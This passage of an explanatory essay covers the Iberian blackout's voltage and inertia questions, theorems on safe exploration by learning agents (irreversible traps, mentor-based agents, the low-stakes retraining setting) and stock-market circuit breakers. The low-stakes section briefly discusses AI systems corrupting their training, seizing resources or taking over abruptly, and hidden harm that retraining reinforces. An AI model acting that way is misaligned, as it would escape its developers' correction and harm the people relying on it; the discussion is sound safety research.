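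Most of Europe keeps lines of this type below 420 kV, but Spain allowed up to 435 kV. Its generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age, so the margin between the highest permitted voltage and a permitted disconnection was only zero to 5 kV from the start. Some generators were set to disconnect at even lower voltages. A limit of 420 kV would have left a margin of 15 to 20 kV for generators that followed the rules.

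The remedy was also slow. At 12:32, about 58% of the capacity of Spain's shunt reactors was in use. Operators had to connect the rest by hand, and they had switched some off only minutes earlier, when the voltage was low. The first large disconnection came less than a minute after the voltage began to rise. As with any hazard that feeds on itself, described earlier, the correction had to arrive before the deviation had grown much.

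The scale that European operators use to classify incidents was also too slow to register the high voltage. According to a section of the final report reproduced in *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal (ENTSO-E)* (2026), the voltage in Spain exceeded 1.1 times its nominal value for 16 seconds, but the scale counts a violation only after 30. The scale is for reporting and doesn't control the grid, but anyone who used it to look for danger would have found no voltage violation in Spain before the blackout.

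### Whether more inertia would have saved the Iberian grid

The expert panel simulated the event with more inertia. It concluded that Spain and Portugal would still have fallen out of step with the rest of Europe if inertia had been much higher, according to *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) by UKERC, a British energy research centre. As Power Magazine explains, the disconnections rapidly weakened the forces that keep generators across the grid turning in step. By contrast, simulations showed that more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

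The fall in frequency fits this account. EPRI (2025), an American research institute for the power industry, reports that the frequency reached 48 Hz between 12:33:18 and 12:33:21. That is a fall of 2 Hz in three seconds, or about 0.7 Hz a second. *Project Inertia Phase II* uses a common standard for inertia, 1 Hz a second, as its criterion for whether parts of the European grid could survive a split. On this rough average, the Iberian grid stayed within that limit as it collapsed.

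Load shedding worked as intended, but it was designed for a shortage of generation, which lowers the frequency. Disconnecting customers reduces the power the lines carry, which can raise the voltage. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) warns that load shedding can therefore sometimes worsen an overvoltage. Iberia was able to keep running on its own when it separated from the rest of Europe in July 2021. ACER's *Final report on the power system separation of Iberia from Continental Europe* (2022) found no major damage from that separation, although some customers lost power.

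A limit on how fast the frequency could fall gave the voltage no comparable protection. Spain had voltage rules, but no automatic defence that could stop a fast, system-wide rise. Each generator's own protection reduced the danger to that generator but increased it for the others. The expert panel recommended automatic shunt reactors, generators that respond to voltage, and the normal European limit of 420 kV.

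Responsibility is still disputed, and some who have published analyses have a stake in the dispute. Red Eléctrica (2025), Spain's grid operator, states that inertia that day was above the level ENTSO-E recommends and blames generators that failed to control voltage as the rules required. EPRI, in a review paid for by the power companies Iberdrola and Endesa, stresses that the number of scheduled generators able to control voltage was the lowest of 2025. The expert panel faulted both the performance of conventional generators and the way Spain managed voltage.

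These accounts are compatible on inertia. Conventional generators provide inertia and can also control voltage, so running more of them might have prevented the blackout, even though their inertia alone would not have. It would be a mistake to conclude from this that the grid lacked inertia, because the generators would have helped by controlling voltage.

### Setting a minimum for inertia

To set a minimum, an operator chooses the largest loss to survive and the fastest fall to accept, then turns the formula around:

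> stored energy ≥ nominal frequency × lost power / (2 × fastest acceptable rate)

| Fastest acceptable rate | Stored energy for a 1 GW loss | Stored energy for a 2 GW loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.125 Hz a second | 200 GW-seconds | 400 GW-seconds |
| 0.5 Hz a second | 50 GW-seconds | 100 GW-seconds |
| 1 Hz a second | 25 GW-seconds | 50 GW-seconds |
| 3 Hz a second | 8.3 GW-seconds | 16.7 GW-seconds |

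An operator without enough inertia can run more spinning machines, limit the largest possible loss, or arrange for generators to tolerate a faster fall in frequency. For example, raising protection settings from 0.125 to 1 Hz per second cuts the required stored energy by seven eighths if the rate of change was the only constraint. But with less stored energy, reserves and load shedding have less time to work, so the operator has to check those separately.

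After the 2016 blackout, AEMO limited the flow on the link between South Australia and Victoria so that losing the link alone would not make the frequency fall faster than 3 Hz a second. The limit allows an import of 600 MW if the state's generators store 5 GW-seconds of energy, and 300 MW if they store 2.5 GW-seconds. AEMO also required a minimum number of conventional generators to be running. The number of generators is simpler to check than their stored energy, and they provide other services as well, but the number is an imprecise measure of stored energy because a large machine can store far more than a small one.

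A limit on the initial rate of change is not enough by itself, so *Project Inertia Phase II* also examined whether a blackout could follow a slower initial change if the frequency later left its safe range. With a shortfall of 1 GW and 50 GW-seconds of inertia, the frequency initially falls at 0.5 Hz a second. Without any response, it would fall by 2.5 Hz in about five seconds.

UKERC reports that sources counted as zero-carbon supplied a record 98.8% of Britain's electricity generation during one half-hour on 22 April 2026. However, the grid operator has so far always needed some power stations, typically gas-fired, to keep the system stable. It hopes to run the grid without them, at first for short periods, once it is confident in the alternatives.

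### When faster response can replace inertia

Batteries can deliver power much sooner than a steam turbine, which makes it possible to run a grid with less inertia. If the reserve is as large as the loss and rises steadily from its start to its full amount, the total drop in frequency is

> drop = initial rate of fall × (time when reserve starts + time when it is complete) / 2

The table compares the reserve from the earlier example with a faster one that starts after half a second and reaches full output after one second. Both must replace 1 GW.

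| Stored energy | Initial rate | Lowest frequency, slow reserve | Lowest frequency, fast reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 GW-seconds | 0.125 Hz a second | 49.25 Hz | 49.91 Hz |
| 100 GW-seconds | 0.25 Hz a second | Below 48.8 Hz | 49.81 Hz |
| 25 GW-seconds | 1 Hz a second | Below 48.8 Hz | 49.25 Hz |
| 10 GW-seconds | 2.5 Hz a second | Below 48.8 Hz | Below 48.8 Hz |

The fast reserve limits the drop to 0.75 Hz with an eighth of the stored energy that the slow one needs. Reserve speed and inertia can therefore substitute for each other in limiting the depth of the drop. Halving the stored energy makes the drop no deeper if the reserve also acts in half the time.

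Fast reserve cannot replace inertia in limiting the initial rate of fall. In the third row, the frequency falls at 1 Hz a second until the fast reserve starts, eight times as fast as in the first row. If small generators disconnect at 0.5 Hz a second, they may do so before the reserve can prevent it, and the reserve is then too small. ENTSO-E notes in its criteria for frequency stability that a steeper fall makes the grid less stable because every deliberate increase in power has a physical delay. The energy in a spinning machine starts to replace the missing power immediately, without any measurement or command.

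Engineers can programme batteries and wind turbines to respond to the rate of change as a spinning machine would. *RoCoF Alternative Phase 2 Study Report*, by the Irish grid operator EirGrid, concluded that such "synthetic inertia" could help limit the rate, but that the devices needed further analysis or testing. If a device has to measure the rate before responding, the trade-off between speed and false alarms described earlier applies. A measurement over a tenth of a second covers only five cycles, and a lightning strike can distort it. Measuring for longer is more reliable but uses up part of the half second.

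Inertia can't replace reserve either. More inertia slows the fall in frequency, but the fall continues until something supplies the missing power or reduces demand. Doubling the stored energy gives the slow reserve twice as long to arrive, which helps only if there is enough reserve.

Equipment that delivers fast power also doesn't help control voltage unless it can absorb or supply reactive power and is set to do so. A *synchronous compensator*, a large machine that spins without generating electricity from fuel, adds inertia and can control voltage. A battery may be able to do both through its electronics, but a test of how quickly it delivers power doesn't measure how it responds to a rise in voltage. An operator replacing a conventional generator therefore has to check each service the generator provided, including those left out of the frequency calculation.

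## What can be proved for agents that learn an unknown environment

A grid operator can calculate in advance how fast the frequency will fall if a power station fails. An agent in an unfamiliar environment has no such formula and must learn what its actions do by taking them, so it may discover that an action does permanent damage only by taking it.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a choice called "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two untried actions and no way to tell them apart beforehand. One leads to high reward forever, say 1 per step, and the other to low reward forever, say 0. If the agent picks one of them with probability p, it loses p × T on average over T steps if that action is the bad one, and (1 − p) × T if it is the good one. Whatever p is, the agent loses on average at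 least half the available reward in one of the two cases.

Any useful guarantee therefore needs a further assumption, which may be that the agent can recover from every mistake, that it knows enough in advance to avoid the bad action, or that it has someone to ask.

### Why most guarantees assume reversible mistakes

An environment is *ergodic* if an agent can get from any state to any other. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, point out that such an environment contains no real danger, because the agent can recover from any mistake. Much of reinforcement learning theory assumes ergodicity. Bartlett and Tewari (2012), in *REGAL*, call essentially the same property "communicating".

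Guarantees of this kind usually concern *regret*, the reward an agent loses compared with the best policy. Learning succeeds if total regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, so that average regret per step shrinks towards zero. In an ergodic environment, an agent can achieve this by trying everything often enough, because after a bad trial it loses reward only until it recovers.

The cost depends on how long recovery takes. The *diameter*, D, is the average number of steps that the best route takes between the two states that are furthest apart. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (2024) cites a result by Jaksch and colleagues that no learning method can guarantee a regret below the order of

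> √(D × number of states × number of actions × T)

With 20 states, 4 actions and a million steps, and ignoring any constant factor, the bound is about 28,000 if D is 10 and 280,000 if D is 1,000. If D is 12,500, the bound is a million, which is all the reward available. An agent can therefore lose as much reward from a mistake that takes very long to undo as from a permanent one. Inertia that slows recovery is a disadvantage here, as it was for the tank with the hired pump.

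A trap makes the diameter infinite, so the guarantee no longer applies. But the diameter can also be infinite without a trap. What Bartlett and Tewari call a weakly communicating environment may contain states that the agent eventually leaves for good whatever it does. The diameter is then infinite because the agent cannot return to those states, but this is harmless because it could not have stayed in them. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) includes a three-state test problem of this kind.

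Wrongly assuming ergodicity is worse than most simplifications. Cohen and colleagues note that a program designed for bell-curve errors often does only slightly worse when the errors follow another pattern, whereas one designed as if every mistake were recoverable may fail catastrophically. Many learning methods deliberately assume the best about untested actions, because a disappointing result will correct that assumption. But if an action leads into a trap, the agent gets that result only when it can no longer escape.

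### Exploring until something breaks

A less demanding goal is *asymptotic optimality*, which requires only that the agent eventually acts as well as possible from whatever situation it has reached. An agent stuck in a trap meets this standard, since no other behaviour would help it. Cohen and colleagues proved that even this goal is dangerous.

They considered agents that must meet the standard in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. They also assumed that the true environment offers no way to earn nearly the maximum reward forever. The proof has four steps:

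1. Suppose the agent tries some course of action only a limited number of times, although the situation in which it could try it keeps recurring.
2. Some other possible environment would have looked exactly the same so far, but would give the maximum reward forever after one more try.
3. The agent has seen nothing that rules this environment out, and it must do well there too. It therefore has to try again, and the same argument applies after every further try.
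4. If a course of action destroys the agent with a probability of at least ε each time, the chance of surviving n separate tries is at most (1 − ε)^n, which shrinks to zero.

With ε at 0.001, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 tries and a 0.7% chance of surviving 5,000.

The exact theorem covers any event, not just destruction. Either the event happens, or the agent eventually has no more recognisable opportunities to cause it with any fixed probability. A slightly weaker version covers agents that are optimal only on average over time. When the event is the agent's own destruction, Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation. They argue that a capable agent in the real world always has some means of destroying itself, and this is why even pens are a concern in psychiatric hospitals.

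That argument is an interpretation, not part of the proof. A permanent fence along a cliff also removes every opportunity to fall off, but few people would say it incapacitates someone walking behind it. The theorem also sets no deadline, so an agent that explores very rarely could last a long time.

An agent can avoid the theorem's conclusion by giving up on some possibilities. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always earns 0.5. The other either earns 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on, or earns 0 forever. The agent initially considers these two cases equally likely. At the start, trying the second action once is worth about 0.59, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and earns nothing, it becomes 99% sure that the action will never earn anything. Another try is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent stops exploring. It avoids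 endless risk this way, but it will miss the change if the action starts earning 1 at step 5,000.

### When no single decision matters much

Another approach lets the agent make mistakes but assumes that a few of them never matter. In the *low-stakes setting*, people care only about an AI system's average behavior over a period much longer than the time they need to collect new data and retrain it. This is the argument from slow change applied to a learning program, with retraining as the corrective action. It requires, among other things, that no AI system can corrupt its training or seize control of resources before the next retraining.

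The formal version has these parts:

- The program receives inputs x[1], x[2], … x[T] and produces outputs y[1], y[2], … y[T].
- U[t](y) is the expected value of the outcome if the program produces output y at step t and behaves as its developers want at every later step.
- ρ is the largest possible difference in U between two outputs at the same step, and so the most that one decision can lose.
- k is the *latency*. Developers can train the program on all data up to step t before it has to decide at step t + k.

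The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with a program that always behaves as its developers want, within the order of

> ρ × k × √T

Suppose a program decides a million refund claims, and a wrong decision costs at most €100. If every decision were as bad as possible, the loss would be €100 million. The table sets the constant factor to 1.

| Latency, k | Possible loss before retraining, ρ × k | Bound on total loss | Share of the worst case |
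|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €100 | €100,000 | 0.1% |
| 10 | €1,000 | €1 million | 1% |
| 100 | €10,000 | €10 million | 10% |
| 1,000 | €100,000 | €100 million | 100% |

In the last row, a program could meet the bound while making every decision as badly as possible. The bound is informative only if k is well below √T. A longer run helps because the bound grows more slowly than the number of decisions. With 100 million decisions and a latency of 1,000, the bound is 10% of the worst case.

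A longer run does not help if ρ × k is already large compared with everything the owner has. Suppose a company worth €10 million lets a program sign contracts that can lose €1 million each, and the latency is 10. The program can bankrupt the company before its first retraining has any effect. In the basic condition, ρ corresponds to the rate bound and k to the delay, so the margin must be much larger than their product.

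### What is proved and what is conjectured

The argument for the bound starts with a program that always behaves well and replaces its decisions with the actual ones, one at a time from first to last. Each replacement lowers the expected outcome by U[t](good output) − U[t](actual output). The total loss is therefore the sum of these differences, and developers could in principle reduce each one by training.

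*Gradient descent* trains a program by repeatedly adjusting its settings in the direction that reduces its loss. For a latency of 1, a standard theorem shows that gradient descent keeps the sum within the order of ρ × √T if the loss is *convex* and the comparison program is fixed. A convex loss is bowl-shaped as the settings vary, so training cannot get stuck in a dip that isn't the lowest.

With a longer latency, developers could run k copies of the program in turn, so that each copy gets feedback on its last decision before it makes the next. Each copy makes T / k decisions, and the total loss is on the order of ρ × √(k × T), which is below the target. For the refund program with a latency of 100, the loss is €1 million instead of €10 million.

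This proof does not cover neural networks, because their losses are not convex. The conjecture is that a similar bound holds relative to the best program that training can find. Its supporters argue that weak training would hinder well-behaved and badly behaved programs alike, and that any satisfactory method must make well-behaved programs nearly as easy to find as badly behaved ones. They consider the experiments they know of broadly consistent with the conjecture, but their argument is still informal.

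Both versions also assume that developers can estimate U without systematic error. Some consequences take years to appear, so in practice developers can only require that the program do as well as a well-behaved one according to their best current estimate of U.

### Deterioration in small steps

Supporters of the low-stakes approach warn that it does not make the world safe. If laws, procedures and infrastructure forced every large change to happen as thousands of small ones, spread over thousands of days, no AI system could take over suddenly. But the situation could still get steadily worse through small changes that nobody understands.

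Retraining corrects only the harm that developers recognise. If each refund decision causes €5 of hidden damage and reviewers score it as a success, retraining reinforces the habit. After a million decisions the damage is €5 million, 50 times the bound for a latency of 1, and it grows in proportion to T instead of √T. As with the slow ecological shifts described earlier, developers have plenty of time to act but no clear sign that they should.

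The obvious objection is that real stakes are not low. Many accounts of AI risk involve an abrupt, irreversible act by a system that had behaved well until then. Supporters accept this, but use the setting to isolate the problem of finding a good training objective and leave catastrophes to other methods. They also see an advantage in making an assumption about the environment rather than about what a program is "trying" to do, because it is more precise and harder for developers to exploit unfairly.

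Critics have also argued that treating the stakes as fixed could favour training methods that raise them. They add that continual retraining shifts the difficulty from the program to its training signal, which has to be right in every new situation. The second point seems more serious, because a training signal that is wrong in the same way each time causes the gradual deterioration.

### Letting a mentor explore

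An agent can get help from someone who already knows how to avoid the worst mistakes, instead of limiting the harm each mistake can do. Cohen and colleagues designed an idealised agent, Mentee, that leaves all exploration to a mentor. It starts with beliefs about how the environment works and how the mentor behaves. The more it expects to learn from letting the mentor act, the more likely it is to hand over control. When it keeps control, it takes the action that looks best.

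They proved that the probability of Mentee handing over to the mentor goes to zero, because its initial uncertainty is finite and so is the amount it can learn. They also proved that Mentee eventually earns at least as much as the mentor would from the same position. This doesn't guarantee that the position is a good one. Mentee can still walk into a trap when it acts on its own and misjudges an unfamiliar situation, and a mentor in the same trap would do no better.

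In a test on a 10-by-10 grid, each square had a 0.2 probability of holding a permanent trap. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. On average over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward than its mentor or any of three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor in about 7% of steps.

A mentor could instead watch the agent and veto dangerous actions, which would interrupt the agent less. Cohen and colleagues prefer this when the mentor can recognise the danger, but they doubt that a mentor always can. The mentor might fail to veto a complicated sequence of actions that is dangerous but doesn't look it, even though a mentor acting alone would never have thought of that sequence.

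### How often an agent must ask

Mentee needs beliefs about every possible environment, which no real computer could handle. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces these beliefs with an assumption about similar situations. At each step, the agent either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent never observes that probability. The product of these probabilities is the chance of avoiding catastrophe through all T steps. Regret here is the mentor's chance minus the agent's.

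The mentor follows a fixed rule and answers before the agent has to act. The rule can be imperfect, but the guarantee is only as good as the mentor. If there is no mentor who is almost always safe, Plaut and colleagues suggest it may be better to avoid the application.

The assumption about similar situations, which they call *local generalization*, is that copying what the mentor did in a similar situation is almost as safe as doing what the mentor would do now:

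> difference in safety ≤ L × distance between the two situations

This is a Lipschitz bound on the loss from applying an old answer to a new situation. The bound is not enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, any agent becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe as the number of steps T grows if the share of steps in which it asks the mentor shrinks to zero, even if the mentor is perfectly safe.

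The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections. Each section has its own right answer, and learning it doesn't help the agent with the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections along a line of length 1, L is 1, and the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million steps. At least 9,000 sections remain unknown, and the agent guesses wrong in about half of them, so it takes about 450,000 wrong actions. Each wrong action adds an average risk of 1 in 40,000, and together they reduce the chance of avoiding catastrophe to about 1 in 77,000.

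The agent can do much better if it knows a simple family of rules that includes the mentor's, such as "brake if the gap is below some distance". A single answer from the mentor then rules out many distances. A standard measure of simplicity is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of situations for which the family contains a rule for every possible pattern of answers. For the braking rules it is 1, because no single distance makes a car brake at 30 m but not at 20 m. The theorem requires this dimension to be finite and the situations to be random enough not to concentrate on a few hard cases. The situations don't need to be random if the Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure of simplicity, is finite.

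The method combines two habits:

1. The agent gives each candidate rule a weight, asks the mentor at random moments, and lowers the weight of rules that gave the wrong answer.
2. In each new situation, it picks a rule according to the weights and notes the action. If it has no sufficiently similar situation on record in which the mentor took that action, it asks.

The first habit makes mistakes rare, and the second keeps the loss from each one small. As T grows, both the regret and the share of steps in which the agent asks go to zero. A longer mission carries less total risk because the agent knows the length in advance and sets a stricter standard of similarity from the start.

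### Help when actions have lasting effects

The 2024 guarantee covers only catastrophe, so it doesn't measure useful work. The 2025 extension adds rewards and allows actions that permanently change which situations come next. Plaut and colleagues compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. An agent that went to Hell while the mentor went to Heaven would therefore fail, even though it would count as asymptotically optimal.

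Local generalization now also requires that copying the mentor's action from a similar situation change the probabilities of the next situation by at most L × distance. The agent can lose reward by acting worse than the mentor in its present situation or by having ended up in a worse situation. Plaut and colleagues proved that these two losses together are at most T + 1 times the simpler model's bound on total irreversible damage. The factor of about T appears because one mistake can reduce reward at every later step.

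If a situation takes n numbers to describe, the lost reward and the number of questions over T steps both grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). This is slower than T, so the average loss per step and the share of steps with a question both go to zero as T grows. The table shows how slowly they fall, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Numbers describing a situation, n | Share of a million steps with a question, 2024 bound | The same, 2025 bound | Steps until the 2025 bound falls to 1% |
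|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% | 10^8 |
| 2 | 25% | 10% | 10^12 |
| 10 | 72% | 53% | 10^44 |
| 100 | 97% | 93% | 10^404 |

These are upper limits, so an agent might ask less often in practice. But with 10 or more numbers, the theorem alone gives little reason to expect that the agent will soon manage by itself. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that starting with a set of recorded examples could greatly reduce the number of questions. They also say the method is not ready for practical use.

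Its hardest requirement, recognising unfamiliar situations without error, is still an unsolved problem. In an example from Plaut and colleagues, a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually carries about the same risk as a 3 mm spot, but if the risk jumps at 3 mm, a description based on size alone breaks the assumption. The agent doesn't need to know L, but without it nobody can calculate how long a mission must be for the guarantee to be useful.

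The models also assume that the mentor responds instantly. A car at 25 m/s travels 68 m in the average takeover time from the driving studies described earlier. Asking for help can replace slowness only if the environment does not change until the mentor answers. Otherwise the basic condition applies again, with the mentor's delay as part of the reaction time.

An agent that copies its mentor also has no guarantee of doing better than the mentor. Plaut and colleagues contrast this with a result by Kosoy (2019), in which the agent can approach the best possible reward if the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. That result requires a limited number of states and of hypotheses about the environment.

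### Learning about traps before reaching them

Without a mentor, an agent has to learn about each trap from something other than falling into it. The optimists' idea of exploring the world in stages, mentioned earlier, can be stated as a condition on a series of learning programs, each more powerful than the last:

1. The first program has a small probability, ε₀, of falling into a trap at each step.
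2. It runs for T₀ steps, few enough that ε₀ × T₀ is far below 1.
3. The second program starts with what the first has learned, and this knowledge keeps its own probability of falling into a trap, ε₁, small as well.
4. The same holds for every later program.

The stages can also be periods in the life of one agent. Suppose a robot can go through either of two doors, one of which hides a pit. If a sign in the corridor shows which one, the robot can explore the corridor first and then choose safely. If the robot can only find out by opening a door, the condition fails and it faces the same problem as in "Heaven or Hell".

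The total risk across all stages also has to be small. With a constant risk of 1% per stage, the chance of a fall passes 50% after 69 stages. If the risk starts at 1% and halves at each stage, the total never exceeds 2%.

Cohen and colleagues describe childhood in similar terms. Parents keep a child's surroundings nearly ergodic, so that the child can break an arm but not a neck. By adulthood, the child should know which unknowns are too dangerous to investigate.

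In general, no learning method can guarantee success if the agent's initial beliefs allow for traps. Some sets of beliefs permit safe learning, but determining whether a given set does is computationally intractable in general. A restricted version of the problem is easier to check. For each hypothesis about the environment, someone lists actions that would be safe if it were true. The agent takes only actions that are safe under every remaining hypothesis and keeps using the results to eliminate hypotheses. It gets stuck if no action is safe under all those that remain. This method resembles that of the robot on muddy ground, which extended its safe area from what it already knew.

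This caution matters because some learning methods have the agent pick a hypothesis at random, weighted by its probability, and act as if it were true. An agent that gave a 5% probability to the hypothesis that nuclear war would be beneficial could then have a 5% chance of starting one in each learning period. Supporters of staged learning recommend optimism only about doubts that can be resolved with little loss, and pessimism about the rest. It is still unknown whether traps in the real world become apparent early enough. The answer depends partly on whether effects fade with distance and time, which is the dispute described earlier.

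### The guarantees compared

| Result | Assumes | Guarantees | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret bounds for ergodic environments | The agent can recover from every mistake | Average loss goes to zero | Permanent damage |
| Impossibility theorem, Cohen and colleagues | The agent must become optimal in every computable environment, and none of its options earns nearly the maximum forever | Any event that stays possible, including destruction, eventually happens | How soon, and agents that stop exploring |
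| Mentee, Cohen and colleagues | A mentor who explores safely, and initial beliefs that include the truth | The agent eventually does as well as the mentor from its current position, and asks ever less | Traps the agent enters when acting alone |
| Low-stakes setting | Small ρ × k, sound scoring of decisions and, for the proof, convex losses | Total loss within the order of ρ × k × √T | Catastrophes, harm that reviewers miss, and a proof for neural networks |
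| Avoiding catastrophe, Plaut and colleagues, 2024 | A prompt mentor, local generalization and a simple, known family of rules | The agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's, and it asks ever less | Reward, and delays in answering |
| Irreversible dynamics, Plaut and colleagues, 2025 | The same, with local generalization for what happens next | Average reward approaches the mentor's, and the agent asks ever less | A practical rate of questions when situations are complex |
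| Staged exploration | Each stage reveals the traps of the next, at a small total risk | Safe learning where the condition holds | A general way to check the condition, and evidence that the real world meets it |

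## Slowing change on purpose

If an agent's delays use up the whole time budget and nobody can shorten them, the agent can still try to make the quantity change more slowly. In the example of the tank with the hired pump, four hours of delays left no workable alarm level. Suppose the owner wants the alarm at 9.0 m. That leaves 1 m below the limit, of which 0.1 m covers gauge error, so the level may rise by at most 0.9 m in four hours, or 0.225 m an hour. The tank's surface is 200 m², so the inflow has to drop from 100 m³ an hour to below 45. The alarm then works, but the tank takes more than twice as long to fill.

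Some quantities have almost no inertia of their own. A share price can fall by a tenth between one trade and the next, because nothing heavy has to move. A software company can send a faulty update to all its customers within minutes. A useful limit on how fast such quantities change has to come from a rule, which people can break, repeal or get around.

### Caps, halts and stages

A cap on speed, such as the smaller inflow, applies all the time, so it protects even an agent that has noticed nothing, but someone bears its drawbacks every day. A halt at a threshold causes little disruption until the quantity reaches that threshold, and then it gives people time to think. It works only if someone measures correctly and the dangerous quantity actually stops.

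People can also make a change in stages and check the results before starting each new one. The change then stops if nobody does the check. If the inspector of a tank is ill, for example, filling stops at the end of the current stage, whereas with only a cap on the fill rate it would continue.

Suppose a company has 10 million customers, and a fault in its new product harms one in 10,000 of them each week. Staff need two weeks to notice the fault and withdraw the product. A full release harms 2,000 people in that time, but a release to 1% of customers harms only 20. A limited release is much less likely to reveal a rare fault. If the fault harms one customer in a million each week, a two-week release to 1% of customers has only an 18% chance of producing even one case. The company would probably go on to a full release, which would harm ten people a week.

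### How trading halts work

Stock exchanges have imposed limits for decades, and researchers have studied the results in detail. A market-wide *circuit breaker* stops all trading in shares when an index falls by a set percentage from the previous day's close. In the United States, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7%, for another 15 minutes if it falls 13%, and for the rest of the day if it falls 20%. The 15-minute halts do not apply after 3:25 p.m.

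The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) describes how American exchanges reached these figures by trial and error. They introduced the first market-wide circuit breakers after the Dow Jones index lost 22.6% in one day in October 1987.

| Year | Falls that stopped trading | Length of halt |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 250 and 400 points (then 12% and 19%) | 1 hour and 2 hours |
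| 1997 | 350 and 550 points (then about 5.4% and 8.5%) | 30 minutes and 1 hour |
| 1998 | 10%, 20% and 30% | Up to 1 hour, up to 2 hours, rest of the day |
| 2012 | 7%, 13% and 20% | 15 minutes, 15 minutes, rest of the day |

The early limits were set in points, so they became tighter as the Dow rose. On 27 October 1997, trading stopped at 2:36 p.m. after a fall of 350 points, or only 4.54%, which the market had reached on 11 earlier days since 1945. Trading resumed at 3:06, but by 3:30 the Dow had reached the second limit, and the exchanges closed for the day. Staff at the US market regulator found little sign that the market had been running out of buyers. The exchanges then widened the limits so far that in May 2010 the Dow dropped about 9% and rebounded within minutes without triggering a halt.

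Halts also take time to carry out. In March 2020, staff at the Chicago futures exchange manually halted futures trading about a minute after each halt in share trading began, and traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts during those delays.

### Four days in January 2016

China's regulator introduced a circuit breaker after share prices swung violently in 2015. The rule halted trading for 15 minutes if the CSI 300 index moved by 5%, and for the rest of the day if it moved by 7%. According to *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017), the index fell 5% on 4 January 2016, the first trading day under the rule, and the fall reached 7% seven minutes after trading resumed. The same thing happened three days later, and the market closed after 13 minutes of trading, according to Caixin's *New Stock Market 'Circuit Breakers' Last Just Four Days* (2016). The regulator suspended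 the rule that evening. By then shares had lost 12% in Shanghai and 15% in Shenzhen since the end of December, according to BOFIT (2016), a research institute at the Bank of Finland.

Investors had a reason to sell besides the rule. After an earlier crash, the government had banned holders of more than 5% of a company from selling their shares for six months. Monash Lens' *Just another bad day in the office for China's lonely stock traders* (2017) reports that the ban was due to end on 8 January and that some analysts expected sales of more than a trillion yuan. A spokesman for the regulator said the circuit breaker was not the main cause of the slump but had done more harm than good, according to Fortune's *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout* (2016).

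Analysts also blamed the small gap between China's two limits, and a rough calculation supports them. Suppose an index moves at random, with a daily standard deviation of 2.5%. If it is down 5% with half the day left, it has about a 26% chance of falling another 2 points before the close, which would take it to the second Chinese limit. If it is down 7% at the same time of day, the chance of it falling another 6 points, to the second American limit, is below 0.1%. Extreme days are more common in real markets than in this calculation, but the difference between the two chances would still be large. Traders in China therefore had good reason to expect a second halt after the first.

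### Why traders may rush towards a halt

That expectation is the basis of the *magnet effect*, in which a halt becomes more likely because traders see it coming. Chen and colleagues showed how it can arise even if every trader is well informed and acts sensibly. Their model has two groups of investors, one more optimistic than the other:

1. The optimists borrow money to hold more shares. This is safe as long as they can sell when bad news arrives.
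2. Once the market closes, they cannot sell. As the index nears the limit, they therefore sell shares and repay their debts while they still can.
3. The pessimists have to buy these shares, and will do so only at a lower price.
4. The lower price brings the index closer to the limit, which gives the remaining optimists more reason to sell.

When a halt closes the market, the price depends entirely on the pessimists' valuation of the shares, however little of the market they own. The extra volatility is greatest when they own little, because the price then has furthest to fall to reach their valuation. As intended, a tight limit narrows the typical gap between the day's highest and lowest prices and makes very large gaps rarer, but prices are more volatile within that range.

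Regulators who choose the threshold for a trading halt from records of a period without halts will underestimate how often the market will reach it, because the rule itself changes how traders behave.

The published version, *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024), adds evidence from real trading. According to Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, the researchers analysed every trade in the main S&P 500 futures contract between 2013 and 2020. As the index approached the limit, large falls became more likely than large rises, people traded more, and prices became more volatile, with volatility rising faster the nearer the limit was. This fits the theory but isn't conclusive, because an index close to the limit has already fallen a long way, and markets are often volatile after large falls whether or not a halt is near.

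### Evidence in favour of halts

The American circuit breaker stopped trading four times in March 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic spread. The Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. Prices fluctuated less after trading resumed, and every share in the S&P 500 was trading again within 15 minutes after each halt ended.

It also found no magnet effect at 7% or 13%. On 11 March the index fell by as much as 6.07% without reaching 7%. After each of the four halts, it fell further, to between 8% and 12.2% below the previous close, but never reached 13%. One near miss is little evidence, and the later falls show only that the 13% limit did not attract the market from a distance. They don't show whether traders had hurried to sell before the 7% limit was reached. Also, the group consisted of representatives of the exchanges and their industry's self-regulator,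 with advisers from large trading and investment firms.

*New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, from the World Federation of Exchanges, provides more direct evidence because it examines the behaviour in dispute. It reports that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the March halts, whereas a magnet effect should have produced the opposite. The federation has an interest in this result because it represents the exchanges that run circuit breakers. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy, however, observed that prices seemed to fall faster as they approached the limit. On three of the four days, they then stayed near it for most of the session.

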